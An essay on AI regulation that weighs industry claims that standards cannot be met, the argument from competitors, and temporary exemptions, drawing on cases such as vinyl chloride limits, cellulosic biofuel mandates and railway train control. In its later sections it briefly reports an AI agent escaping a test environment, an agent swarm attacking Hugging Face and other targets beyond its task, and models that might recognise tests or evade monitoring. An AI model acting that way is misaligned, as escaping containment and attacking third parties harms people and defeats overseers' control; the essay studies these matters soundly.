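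Measuring results is not enough unless someone acts on them. Responsible Care members had to report their toxic releases to the government, and the public could read the figures, but the members still improved no faster than other companies. A binding duty to follow a plan matters less when the plan saves money, as it often did in Massachusetts. The duty matters much more for AI, because the strongest safeguards are expensive and may slow a company down.

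SB 53 binds developers more tightly than Responsible Care bound its members, but it doesn't let any official reject a framework for being too weak. New York may be able to add some review by regulation. Its new office would then have to compete with AI companies for people who understand frontier models well enough to find what a developer has left out.

A regulator with the power to reject plans would also need some idea of how much danger is acceptable, because it could not otherwise judge a safety case too weak. Process duties were supposed to avoid that question. British regulators ask whether a risk is as low as reasonably practicable, but they also treat some risks as intolerable whatever it would cost to reduce them. An AI regulator that applied only the first test would have to approve a very dangerous model if nobody knew how to make it safer. Adding the second test would bring back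 an outcome standard, perhaps one that no developer could meet.

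## Whether industry is right when it says a standard cannot be met

To find out whether a standard can be met, a regulator usually has to ask the companies that would pay to meet it, and they save money if the regulator believes it can't be. People who want to lower an unmeetable standard must assume the companies are right, while people who expect a strict rule to force new technology must assume the companies are bluffing or underestimating their own engineers. Only people who would rather halt an activity than accept its danger can take a position without knowing whether the companies are right.

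Old rules offer a way to check, because researchers can compare what people predicted with what happened.

### Predicted and actual costs

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, compared regulators' cost estimates for 25 environmental and workplace rules, 18 of them US federal, with later studies of the actual costs. They generally called an estimate accurate if the two figures were within 25% of each other.

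| What the regulator predicted | Too high | Accurate | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Cost per unit of pollution removed | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Amount of pollution removed | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |

Regulators therefore overestimated the total cost of about half the rules and underestimated it for only two. Innovation explains part of the overestimation. In one case outside the sample, officials expected a strict limit on a chemical in beef to force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle. Farmers had to destroy only three because they found ways to reduce the contamination.

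But a rule can also cost less than predicted because companies ignore it. Suppose a regulator expects 100 plants to spend $200,000 each, or $20 million in all. If half the plants do nothing and the others spend $300,000 each, the total is only $15 million, even though complying costs each plant 50% more than the regulator predicted. Something like this happened with OSHA's 1976 rule on coke ovens. Companies spent far less than OSHA expected, mainly because many did not fully comply, while each unit of improvement cost more than OSHA had estimated.

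The result also depends on which cases were studied. Eight of the 25 rules used tradable permits, charges or similar incentives, which are rare in regulation as a whole but popular with the economists who write such studies. Regulators overestimated the unit cost of seven of those eight. Among the other 17 rules, they overestimated it five times and underestimated it six times, so the apparent bias toward overestimation disappears. The sample also contains only rules that governments adopted, so it leaves out any proposal that a regulator rightly dropped because nobody could comply.

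These were regulators' estimates, and there is less evidence about industry's own. Harrington and colleagues cite a 1980 consultancy study in which both the EPA and industry tended to overestimate spending on pollution control, industry by somewhat more. They also note that early industry estimates of the cost of cutting sulphur dioxide reached $1,500 a ton, while permits to emit a ton later sold for about $150. Some of that gap was due to cheaper rail transport for low-sulphur coal, which was unrelated to the rule.

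A company can overestimate the cost of meeting a standard without lying. Before a rule is final, it has little reason to pay engineers to find the cheapest way to comply, so it may quote the price of equipment already on sale. Its forecast may also have been right for the original deadline and seem wrong only because the regulator granted a delay, during which somebody found a better method.

In *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, looked more directly at claims that a rule was unworkable. It followed up eight OSHA rules. Industry had argued that complying with six of them would be unworkable, but in five of those six cases the most affected companies complied without great difficulty. Textile mills met a limit on cotton dust for about a third of the predicted cost,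 largely because they were already replacing old machines to compete with foreign mills. Metal foundries met a formaldehyde limit for about half the predicted cost, mostly by switching to resins that contained less formaldehyde instead of installing ventilation.

Eight rules are a small sample, and Harrington and colleagues reused most of them, so the evidence from the two studies overlaps. But the office deliberately included controversial rules that looked hard to meet, which makes the result of five out of six more impressive.

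### Vinyl chloride at work

The best-known of the five false alarms concerns vinyl chloride, the raw material of PVC plastic. In January 1974 the tyre and chemical company B. F. Goodrich reported that three workers at its plant in Louisville had died of a very rare liver cancer. By spring, companies had reported 13 deaths among workers in the industry. OSHA cut the permitted exposure from 500 parts per million to 50 in April and set a permanent limit of 1 in October.

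Industry had said that even much milder limits were unworkable. In March a working group of the Manufacturing Chemists' Association called anything below 50 "all but impossible to meet", according to the Cry Wolf Project, an advocacy site that collects mistaken industry predictions. A representative of Hooker Chemical testified in July that the company could not keep its plants open under the proposed rule, and predicted at least 50,000 job losses.

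OSHA's own consultant largely agreed with the companies. It doubted that PVC plants could get average exposure below 10 to 15 parts per million by engineering alone. It also calculated that cutting exposure to nearly zero would raise the price of vinyl chloride by about 70%, compared with 4% for cutting it to 2 to 5 parts per million. The consultant was independent, but it gathered its information mainly by visiting the companies.

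OSHA replied that no company had yet tried every available method, so all these forecasts were guesses. Workers at many plants still climbed into the reactors to chip plastic off the walls, although other plants used machines or high-pressure water. Goodrich had already cut average exposure at several plants from 35–40 parts per million to 12–13 within months. The manufacturers sued. In *Society of the Plastics Industry v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration*, Clark (1975), a retired Supreme Court justice, rejected their case and wrote that they needed "more faith in their own technological potentialities". He noted that they had made similar predictions about the limit of 50 parts per million and then improved greatly within weeks. The rule also let companies use respirators where engineering alone could not meet the limit.

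The vinyl chloride rule allowed up to seven years for the engineering work. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the industry fully complied within 18 months, for about a quarter of the $1 billion the consultant had predicted. Most of the improvement came from methods that people had discussed before the rule. The main surprise was a process that stripped leftover vinyl chloride out of the plastic and also improved production. A company began selling it within a year.

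### The smelters that did not comply

The exception among the six was OSHA's 1978 limit on lead in workplace air. The office studied its effect on companies that melt down scrap such as old batteries. OSHA gave them five years to cut lead levels from 200 micrograms per cubic metre to 50, mainly through better equipment, and counted partly on a new smelting process. The only American company that used the process went bankrupt. The price of lead also collapsed, which left the smelters with little money to invest.

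By 1994 most of these plants still exceeded the old limit of 200. They had spent at most $20 million on equipment, while OSHA had expected them to spend $150 million. Harrington and colleagues classify this as a rule whose total cost the regulator overestimated, which shows how misleading that category can be. The lead in workers' blood did fall markedly, but this was due to respirators, cleaner clothing and other rules on lead rather than the engineering that the standard demanded.

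### A fuel that hardly existed

In 2007 Congress required American refiners and importers to buy rising amounts of cellulosic biofuel, which is made from switchgrass, crop waste and similar material. Nobody was making it commercially at the time. The law also required the EPA to forecast the next year's production each November, starting from an estimate by the government's Energy Information Administration. If the forecast was below the volume in the law, the EPA had to lower the requirement to match it and offer credits that refiners could buy in place of the fuel.

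| Year | Volume in the law (million gallons) | Energy Information Administration's forecast | EPA's forecast | Actual production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 100 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 2011 | 250 | 3.9 | 6.6 | 0 |
| 2012 | 500 | 6.9 | 8.7 | Almost none |

The law counts gallons by their energy content, so the columns are not exactly comparable, but the difference is trivial beside the shortfall.

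Oil companies challenged the EPA's figure for 2012. The agency had admitted that it wanted its forecast to promote growth in the industry. In *American Petroleum Institute v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Williams (2013) wrote for a federal appeals court that the law required a neutral prediction, and that the EPA had let "the wish be father to the thought". The judge accepted that regulators may set standards that force industry to develop new technology. If there is no theoretical objection to a device, an agency need only identify the main steps in developing it and give plausible reasons to think industry can complete them in time.

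The EPA put pressure on refiners, but only the biofuel producers had the expertise and the prospect of profit. Williams summed up the policy as "Do a good job, cellulosic fuel producers. If you fail, we'll fine your customers." California's bar on nuclear plants also put pressure on the wrong party.

The misleading forecasts in this case came from biofuel producers, which had predicted substantial output for 2011 and made nothing. The EPA relied on the dates when the producers expected to open their plants, whereas the Energy Information Administration (EIA) assumed that a new commercial plant would run at a quarter of its capacity in its first year. The EIA's method was still too optimistic, but less so.

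The EPA kept lowering the requirements "year after year", as the same appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, put it in 2024. Biofuel producers sued, arguing that the cuts were too large, and oil companies sued, arguing that they were too small. The court settled disputes over every year from 2010 to 2019. The shortage also contributed to shortfalls in the wider programme. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)* (2025), the country missed the law's volumes for advanced biofuel and for all renewable fuel from 2014 to 2022. Other reasons included slow technical progress, poor infrastructure and the EPA's delays in approving new kinds of fuel.

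The refiners were right that the original volumes of cellulosic biofuel were unachievable. The law called for 16 billion gallons for 2022. Since 2023 the EPA has set the volumes itself, but it still overestimated production. It projected 1.09 billion gallons' worth of credits for 2024, then proposed a partial waiver because production was falling short (EPA, 2025). Even that production depended heavily on the agency's 2014 decision to count landfill gas as cellulosic fuel.

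### Electric cars, too early

California's experience with electric cars shows that companies can become able to meet a standard that they once correctly said was impossible. In 1990 the state's air regulator required 2% of the cars that the largest carmakers sold there in 1998 to produce no emissions, rising to 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003. General Motors had just shown a promising electric prototype. The carmakers objected that batteries were too heavy and expensive and gave too little range for customers to want the cars.

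In 1995 a panel of battery experts advised the regulator that better batteries would not be commercially ready by 1998. The next year the regulator dropped the requirements for 1998 to 2002. It kept the 10% target for 2003 but later weakened it.

Electric cars eventually became practical with lithium-ion batteries, which manufacturers had first developed for portable electronics. By 2023 about a quarter of new cars sold in California were zero-emission, well above the share that the carmakers had called unrealistic. The mandate probably helped, since Tesla earned money by selling surplus credits to other carmakers, but it is hard to separate its effect from that of subsidies and cheaper batteries. The carmakers had been right about 1998, but the standard was achievable in principle.

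### What distinguished the true claims from the false one

| Claim | Was there a known technical route? | What did independent experts think? | Had anyone seriously tried? | Was the claim right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVC plants cannot reach 1 part per million | Yes, mostly methods already in use somewhere | OSHA's consultant agreed with industry | Only in part, with fast progress | No |
| Lead smelters cannot reach 50 micrograms | Partly, but one important process was unproven | They disagreed | Few smelters invested enough to find out | Largely, for engineering alone |
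| Refiners cannot buy the required biofuel | Not at commercial scale | Government forecasters expected a small fraction of the target | Yes, and the producers failed | Yes |
| Carmakers cannot sell enough electric cars by 1998 | Yes for the car, no for a good enough battery | The battery panel agreed with industry | Yes, on a small scale | Yes, for that date |

Independent experts were right about the batteries but wrong about vinyl chloride, where most of their information came from the companies. The state of the technology was a better guide to whether a standard could be met. PVC plants needed to adopt methods that other plants already used, whereas the biofuel producers still had to make theirs work at scale.

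If a company would profit from meeting a standard and tries hard but fails, as the biofuel producers did, its failure is good evidence that the task is difficult. A claim that the standard cannot be met is much weaker evidence when it comes from a company that has not tried and would rather avoid the expense. Honda's early success in meeting the 1970 car emission limits fits this pattern.

In all four cases, inspectors could measure the result by sampling air or counting gallons or cars, so people eventually found out whether industry was right.

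### Applying this to AI

Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards are the nearest AI equivalent to the vinyl chloride limit, although the company never called them impossible. To meet its own rule on misuse, it developed increasingly accurate classifiers, which are programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic says the framework pushed it to do this, and that some other companies have since adopted similar classifiers to guard against biological weapons.

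The success needs the same scrutiny as the cheap rules in Harrington's sample. The cost may have been "reasonable" partly because the security standard was narrowed late and the filtering of contractors' chats lapsed. Even so, the classifiers exist and outsiders can attack them, so a company that now claimed it could not build any would not be believable.

RAND's SL5 falls between the cases of vinyl chloride and biofuel. It largely passes the test Williams described, since most of the known steps are engineering. A regulator could still repeat the EPA's mistake with the refiners, because RAND expects that SL5 will probably require help from national security agencies. A rule that punished only the companies would pressure them to do some work that they cannot do themselves.

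Proving that a highly capable model is aligned is further from feasible than producing cellulosic biofuel was in 2007, when chemists could already make the fuel in small amounts and measure how much they had. Nobody has a comparable small-scale proof of alignment to build on. Testing is the obvious method, but in theory a model might recognise the test. A law that required proof by 2030 on the assumption that researchers would find a way would be based on hope, though a legislature could still pass it to keep such models switched off.

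In the older cases, the people who said a standard was impossible to meet were mostly those who would have to pay to meet it. With AI, critics of the industry say so too. Greenblatt, for instance, was not asking for a weaker rule. A developer's own admission that it cannot prove its model safe deserves more trust if the law would then block the model than if it would lower the standard.

### Evidence that would settle a claim

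A regulator can start by asking the company what it has tried, what it spent and what happened, with penalties for false answers. The answers would have shown that the PVC makers' case was weak in 1974, and they would show whether an AI company has tried and failed to protect its weights or has not bought the equipment.

Engineers who do not rely on the company for facts could then list the remaining steps and say which need a discovery. Suppliers and smaller rivals are useful witnesses because they gain if the standard can be met, though the example of the biofuel producers shows that a regulator should discount their promises too. The regulator can also check how accurate each witness has been in the past. Williams noted that a forecasting method looks less reasonable the longer someone keeps using it after it has failed.

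A trial is better evidence than a forecast of whether a standard can be met. For SL5, a government could pay for one computing centre built to the standard, have its own intelligence services try to steal a model from it, and publish how much the protection cost and how much it reduced productivity. A single company has little reason to pay for such a trial, since success would oblige it to protect all its centres the same way.

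To test developers' claim that they cannot prove a model is aligned, researchers could secretly train some models to have hidden aims and ask developers to distinguish them from models not trained this way. Repeated failure would be good evidence for the claim, but success would show only that the developers' methods work on models of that ability with aims of that kind. Evaluators such as METR or a government institute could run the trials, but they would need access to the companies' strongest internal models.

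No number of failed attempts can prove that a standard will stay out of reach, because one later success would refute the claim. A regulator should therefore ask companies that say they cannot meet a standard to specify a date and a budget. Others can check a prediction such as "We cannot do this by 2028 for less than $5 billion," and a regulator who accepts it in 2026 has not agreed that the standard will still be out of reach in 2035.

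## Whether competitors and rival states justify a lower standard

A company that can meet a standard may still want an exemption because its competitors will not meet it. The argument is that if others will build dangerous models anyway, a company that holds back does little to reduce the danger and loses customers, researchers and influence over regulation to less careful firms. Anthropic relied on this reasoning when it dropped its pause commitment in February 2026. But that November it delayed its next model to improve security and alignment, even though its rivals were only months behind.

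### Escape clauses

Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote the argument into their safety frameworks. Anthropic's clause dates from the second version of its policy, in 2024, and OpenAI's from *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| | Anthropic, 2024 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| When the company may lower its safeguards | A rival passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
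| What it must establish first | That the rival's actions pose a serious risk to the world | That the risk landscape has "actually changed", and that the adjustment will not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm |
| How far the safeguards may fall | No stated limit | They must remain more protective than the rival's |
| What it must do in public | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own, and press the US government to regulate | Acknowledge that it is making an adjustment |

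OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's because OpenAI has to wait for a rival's release, whereas Anthropic could have acted on a forecast. But how far OpenAI may lower its safeguards depends on the least careful company. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attempts to get help with a weapon, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 80%. OpenAI could then go down to 81%, and so could every other company with the same clause. Only the condition about overall risk might prevent this, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

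Anthropic rewrote its whole policy in 2026 instead of invoking its clause. OpenAI has promised to announce any adjustment, so using its clause in secret would break that promise.

### How much risk one company's restraint removes

Suppose five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. A government that wants to keep the total risk below 1% cannot let any of them proceed, since even one would exceed the limit. If it instead lets each developer add up to 2 percentage points of risk, all five may proceed. The chance that none of them causes a catastrophe is 0.98 to the fifth power, or about 90.4%, so the total risk is about 9.6%, almost ten times the original limit, even though every developer has obeyed the rule.

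If one of the five companies stops, the total risk falls by 1.8 points to 7.8%. This reduction is nearly all of the risk the company was responsible for, so its restraint is not futile even though most of the total remains. The argument from rivals therefore fails when the dangers are independent, though it works better under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Total risk if all five proceed | Total risk if one stops | Effect of stopping |
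|---|---|---|---|
| Independent dangers of 2% each | 9.6% | 7.8% | Removes 1.8 points |
| One shared danger of 2%, such as a terrorist who could use any of the models | 2.0% | 2.0% | None |
| A shared danger of 1%, plus an independent 1% for each developer | 5.9% | 4.9% | Removes about 1 point |
| Independent dangers, but the careful firm's presence halves the risk from each of the other four | 5.9% | 7.8% | Adds 1.9 points |
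| Independent dangers, but a firm with a 3% risk takes the place of the one that stops | 9.6% | 10.5% | Adds 0.9 points |

The fourth row represents Anthropic's case for its own existence. To make up for its own 2%, a careful firm would have to lower each rival's risk from 2% to about 1.5%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks a firm can do this through what he calls a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices won them over. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in those practices.

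That mechanism is plausible, but his evidence is his own recollection, and interest in a practice does not establish that risk falls by a quarter. Amodei also admits that leading the field speeds it up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards safer practices. He thinks this is a poor trade because he considers even the best current practices woefully inadequate. Amodei says that a company in second place can still get others to improve their safety practices, though less effectively, which weakens the case for staying in front.

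Some people think the first company to build superintelligence will determine how things turn out, so it is wrong to add up separate risks. Roger Dearnaley takes this view in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). He argues that if things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic moves quickly and a 60% chance when anyone else does, Anthropic would be making a bad bet by stopping alone.

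His conclusion depends on Anthropic not making the others more reckless. Nobody has measured the probabilities involved, but suppose Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of arriving first. If it stays in the race, the chance of a good outcome is a third of 80% plus two thirds of 60%, or about 67%, compared with 60% if it leaves. But if the extra competition makes its rivals hurry and lowers their chance of a good outcome from 60% to 50%, the overall chance falls to 60%, no better than if Anthropic had left.

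A legislature, unlike a company, can bind all domestic competitors at once. If four of the five developers in the first example are American, a US law that stops all four cuts the total risk from 9.6% to 2%. Domestic competition can excuse a company that weakens a voluntary promise, but it gives lawmakers no reason to weaken a binding rule, since they have to worry only about developers outside their jurisdiction.

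### Exempting polluters for national security

Under section 112(i)(4) of the US Clean Air Act, the president may exempt a plant from limits on hazardous air pollutants for up to two years if he determines that the technology to meet them "is not available" and that an exemption serves national security. Both conditions must hold, so the power of a rival state is not enough by itself to justify an exemption. No president had used the provision before 2025, according to *A Free Pass to Polluters*, a critical account by the environmental group NRDC. President Trump used it seven times that year.

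It was easy for companies to apply for an exemption. According to Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *EPA Invites Regulated Industries to Apply for Exemption*, the EPA asked plants covered by nine Biden administration rules to explain why they qualified on March 12, 2025, and posted an invitation on its website on March 24. Companies could send requests to a special e-mail address until March 31, according to the law firm Taft's *EPA Announces a New Initiative*. The EPA was reconsidering the same rules at the time. Its *Clean Air Act Section 112 Presidential Exemption Information* told companies that a request did not entitle them to an exemption and that the president would decide each request on its merits.

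Coal power plants received the first exemptions in April. On July 17 Trump signed four more proclamations, covering coal plants, chemical makers, iron-ore processors and companies that sterilise medical equipment. *Trump Air Emissions Carveouts Cloud The Regulatory Picture* (Sowecke and Self, 2025) describes these proclamations as two-year exemptions for key industries. Copper smelters and coke ovens followed in the autumn.

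One applicant, the mining company Freeport-McMoRan, sought relief for its copper smelter in Miami, Arizona. It argued that removing a ton of toxic metals would cost 16 to 123 times the EPA's customary limit of $1.3 million, or roughly $21 million to $160 million. That may be a good reason to think the rule wasteful, but a company can know the price of a technology only if someone could supply it. Freeport-McMoRan responded that the act does not define "available", and that Congress left the decision to the president without letting judges review it.

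NRDC says that none of the seven proclamations gave a meaningful technical or security reason. Environmental groups have sued. If the courts accept Freeport-McMoRan's reading, the two conditions will limit a president only if he chooses to follow them. The equivalent for AI would be a law that let the president excuse a developer from a security standard because China is close behind. To keep the president from exempting whichever companies he wanted to help, such a law would need to define what counts as unavailable, require the developer to publish its evidence, and let a court review the decision.

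### The slowdown of late 2026

Several leading AI companies slowed down in 2026, which suggests that competition does not make restraint impossible. OpenAI said in August that it was slowing the development and release of new models over security and alignment concerns (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*). In September it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment. OpenAI says it did this "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

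That same month, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

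Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to show the behaviour that safety researchers need to study, but he now believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits, and that governments seek an understanding with authoritarian states. He committed Anthropic to hosting the evaluators whether or not other companies did.

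The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the call for a general slowdown within a day, according to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI companies their chips, had already dissented. But a company can endorse a general slowdown without yet giving anything up.

On November 30, Amodei announced steps by Anthropic that would slow its own development. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models required better alignment and security than the company had at the time, so it delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also paused general releases of new advanced models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that the company would extend the delay if necessary. After training a model that advances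 the frontier, Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using it to improve later models.

OpenAI paused after an accident, but Amodei says no accident prompted Anthropic's pause. Anthropic paused after finding that it fell short of a standard it had set. Nine months earlier, it had told the public that it could not promise to pause alone.

Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled its effect. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. He thinks the model understates the effect a little.

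The 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development. Lifland expects that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates suggest that the least demanding measure that could be called a pause may also be the least useful, but they are all medians from one group's model and very uncertain.

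Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had given up anything. It might have recently finished pretraining one set of models and be using its computers for their later training, as it would have done anyway. The outside evaluators could check this if Anthropic lets them see how it uses its computing power.

### Limits that rivals could share

A company that fears falling behind can hold back more easily if its rivals accept the same limit. On the day Amodei published his second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed such limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Companies would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve.

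Constantin notes that the proposal leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the essay, Downes (2026) calls it a fancy way of "saying there are no limits". That is a little harsh, since OpenAI does suggest that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But nobody has set the limit yet, so a company cannot know whether its rivals are respecting it.

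OpenAI also suggested a measure called perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text. A perplexity of eight means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the pretraining loss. A lower figure means better prediction, and models with lower figures have generally been more capable.

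Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea and published his company's figures, but in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) he identified three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The most basic is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. According to his figures, as given in the Chinese news report 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

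Kaplan also objects that companies could change their training so that the loss looks worse while the model remains just as able, which would let them evade the limit with almost no downside. Or they could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training exercises of this kind contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) mentions Anthropic's further concern that companies could spend the waiting time finding better training methods and then leap ahead.

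Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures are closer to the actual danger, but companies will find it harder to agree on them. METR and Anthropic could not be sure whether the pace of research had doubled, even though they were on good terms and shared the same data. Competitors who suspect each other of cheating would have more trouble. Even so, the two companies have moved from arguing about whether anyone can risk restraint to arguing about how to measure it.

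### What a lead makes affordable

The slowdown disproves the strongest form of the argument from rivals, that no company can accept a delay that hurts it unless the others delay first. The milder claim, that companies can accept only short delays, could still be true. Anthropic was also in an unusually good position to wait, and a company in fourth place might have decided differently. The political scientist Dave Karpf had described Anthropic in September as winning the AI race, and Dearnaley points out that safety problems had delayed OpenAI by about as much.

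The companies also have other reasons to call for a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that it can revise them whenever they get in its way. Karpf notes that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone selling shares to the public. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, observes that the big American companies are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models reduce their commercial advantage.

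Karpf is most persuasive on the outside evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but governments impose those supervisors and can punish a bank that ignores them. Karpf predicts that evaluators who sit beside Anthropic's staff, do similar work and earn a fifth as much will eventually apply for jobs there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron.

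His broader charge, that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself, fits the November essay less well. Amodei asks there for compulsory testing and evaluators, and wants the government to be able to block both releases and internal training that present an unacceptable risk. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. A rule that suits Anthropic may still make the public safer, but the conflict of interest is a reason for someone else to write the details.

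### China

A law that bound every American developer would still leave Chinese developers free to continue. Amodei therefore calls stopping AI development entirely infeasible and undesirable, arguing that democracies "must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He estimates that the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, and would protect it by restricting exports of advanced chips while seeking cooperation on safety. The American and Chinese governments have taken a small step toward cooperation by agreeing to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

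In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Avi Parrack of the research group Forethought thinks a lead of a few months is the wrong measure. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and that a leading American company has perhaps 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. This might make the American company's research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. At that ratio, the American company could in theory pause its research for more than five months of every year and still keep up.

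Computing power also determines how many AI workers a country can run. If China spends half of its one unit on research, the United States could match that and still have 8.5 of its nine units left, 17 times as much as China. Parrack adds that rushing can itself cause delays, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months.

He acknowledges that the advantage could shrink if export controls fail, or if China pools its computers while American companies keep theirs apart. Theft is a more serious problem, because a Chinese group that steals a model's weights gets the benefit of American research at once, however slow its own research is. The China argument therefore doesn't justify relaxing every safety rule. It may justify a shorter wait before release, but it is a reason to tighten the rules on protecting weights, even where they slow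 research down, because relaxing them would make it easier for China to catch up.

Lifland draws a different conclusion from the same rivalry. He thinks developers need many years to learn how to make superintelligence safe, far longer than any American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing. He therefore accepts the argument from rivals only as a last resort, after the United States has tested whether China will cooperate, whereas people who cite China to justify a lower standard usually assume it will refuse.

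### How to test the argument

The best evidence would be how rivals respond to a costly delay by Anthropic. If OpenAI, Google or xAI then postpones a large training run by six weeks or more without an accident prompting it, Amodei's idea of a race to the top will look much stronger. If they use the time to overtake Anthropic, and it then cuts its own delay short, the pessimists will have been right about competition. Rivals that only matched Anthropic's words would not support either view. Whether Anthropic loses customers or researchers during the delay also matters, because the argument for a lower standard assumes that a company loses influence when it holds back.

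Researchers could measure how far the dangers from different models overlap, at least for misuse. They could ask skilled testers to plan a simulated attack using every available model except one company's, then repeat the test with that company's model included. If the testers do equally well both times, withdrawing the model would achieve little, but if they do much worse without it, the company cannot use its rivals' models as an excuse. No comparable test exists for the danger that a model escapes its developer's control. The dangers from different models are more likely to be independent in that case, and a company that claims its restraint would make no difference should have to explain why.

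## Whether exemptions and extensions end

Companies usually ask for temporary relief from a safety standard, whether they say that compliance is impossible or that their rivals will not comply. Supporters say relief gives companies time to reach the original standard. Opponents expect the first extension to make the second easier to get, and so on until the standard is forgotten. Both have happened. American railroads finished installing automatic braking five years late, while NASA kept waiving a restriction on shuttle launches until it lost a shuttle and its crew.

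### Automatic braking on American railroads

On September 12, 2008, the engineer of a commuter train in Chatsworth, California, was texting and passed a red signal. His train hit a freight train head-on, and 25 people died. Congress responded within weeks by ordering railroads to install positive train control by the end of 2015. This technology tracks a train's position and speed and applies the brakes if the crew is speeding or passes a stop signal. The order covered routes that carry passengers or certain poisonous chemicals, which total about 58,000 miles, or roughly 40% of the network.

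The basic idea behind positive train control was old. Germany, Britain and France had used some form of automatic train control since the 1930s, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Status Update on Positive Train Control Implementation* (2016). But American railroads run trains on one another's tracks, so their systems had to work together. They also needed radio frequencies and permits for thousands of antenna towers. In September 2015, Congress's audit office, the GAO, reported in *Positive Train Control* that 20 of the 29 railroads it reviewed expected to finish one to five years late.

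Congress had deliberately given the regulator no power to extend the deadline for installing train control. METRO Magazine's *GAO* (2015) reported railroads' warning that they would probably have to shut down traffic on major routes without an extension. In May 2015, a derailment in Philadelphia killed eight people and stalled the extension. Train control would have prevented the derailment. Congress still passed the extension that October, two months before the deadline.

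The new deadline was the end of 2018, and it came with conditions. Each railroad had to file a plan stating how much equipment it would install and how many employees it would train each year. It also had to report its progress annually, and the government published these reports. The regulator required quarterly reports as well. It could fine a railroad that missed its own targets, and it did so in 2017.

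A railroad could get up to two more years only if it met six criteria, which included having all its equipment and radio frequencies by the end of 2018. The U.S. Code's *Implementation of positive train control systems* barred the regulator from approving any date beyond those two years. But Congress had also taken away the regulator's power to reject a railroad's plan and required it to grant the extra time to any railroad that met the criteria.

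| Date | Required route miles with train control in operation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2016 | 10,163 | 18% |
| End of 2018 | 45,933 | 79% |
| June 2019 | About 50,300 | 87% |
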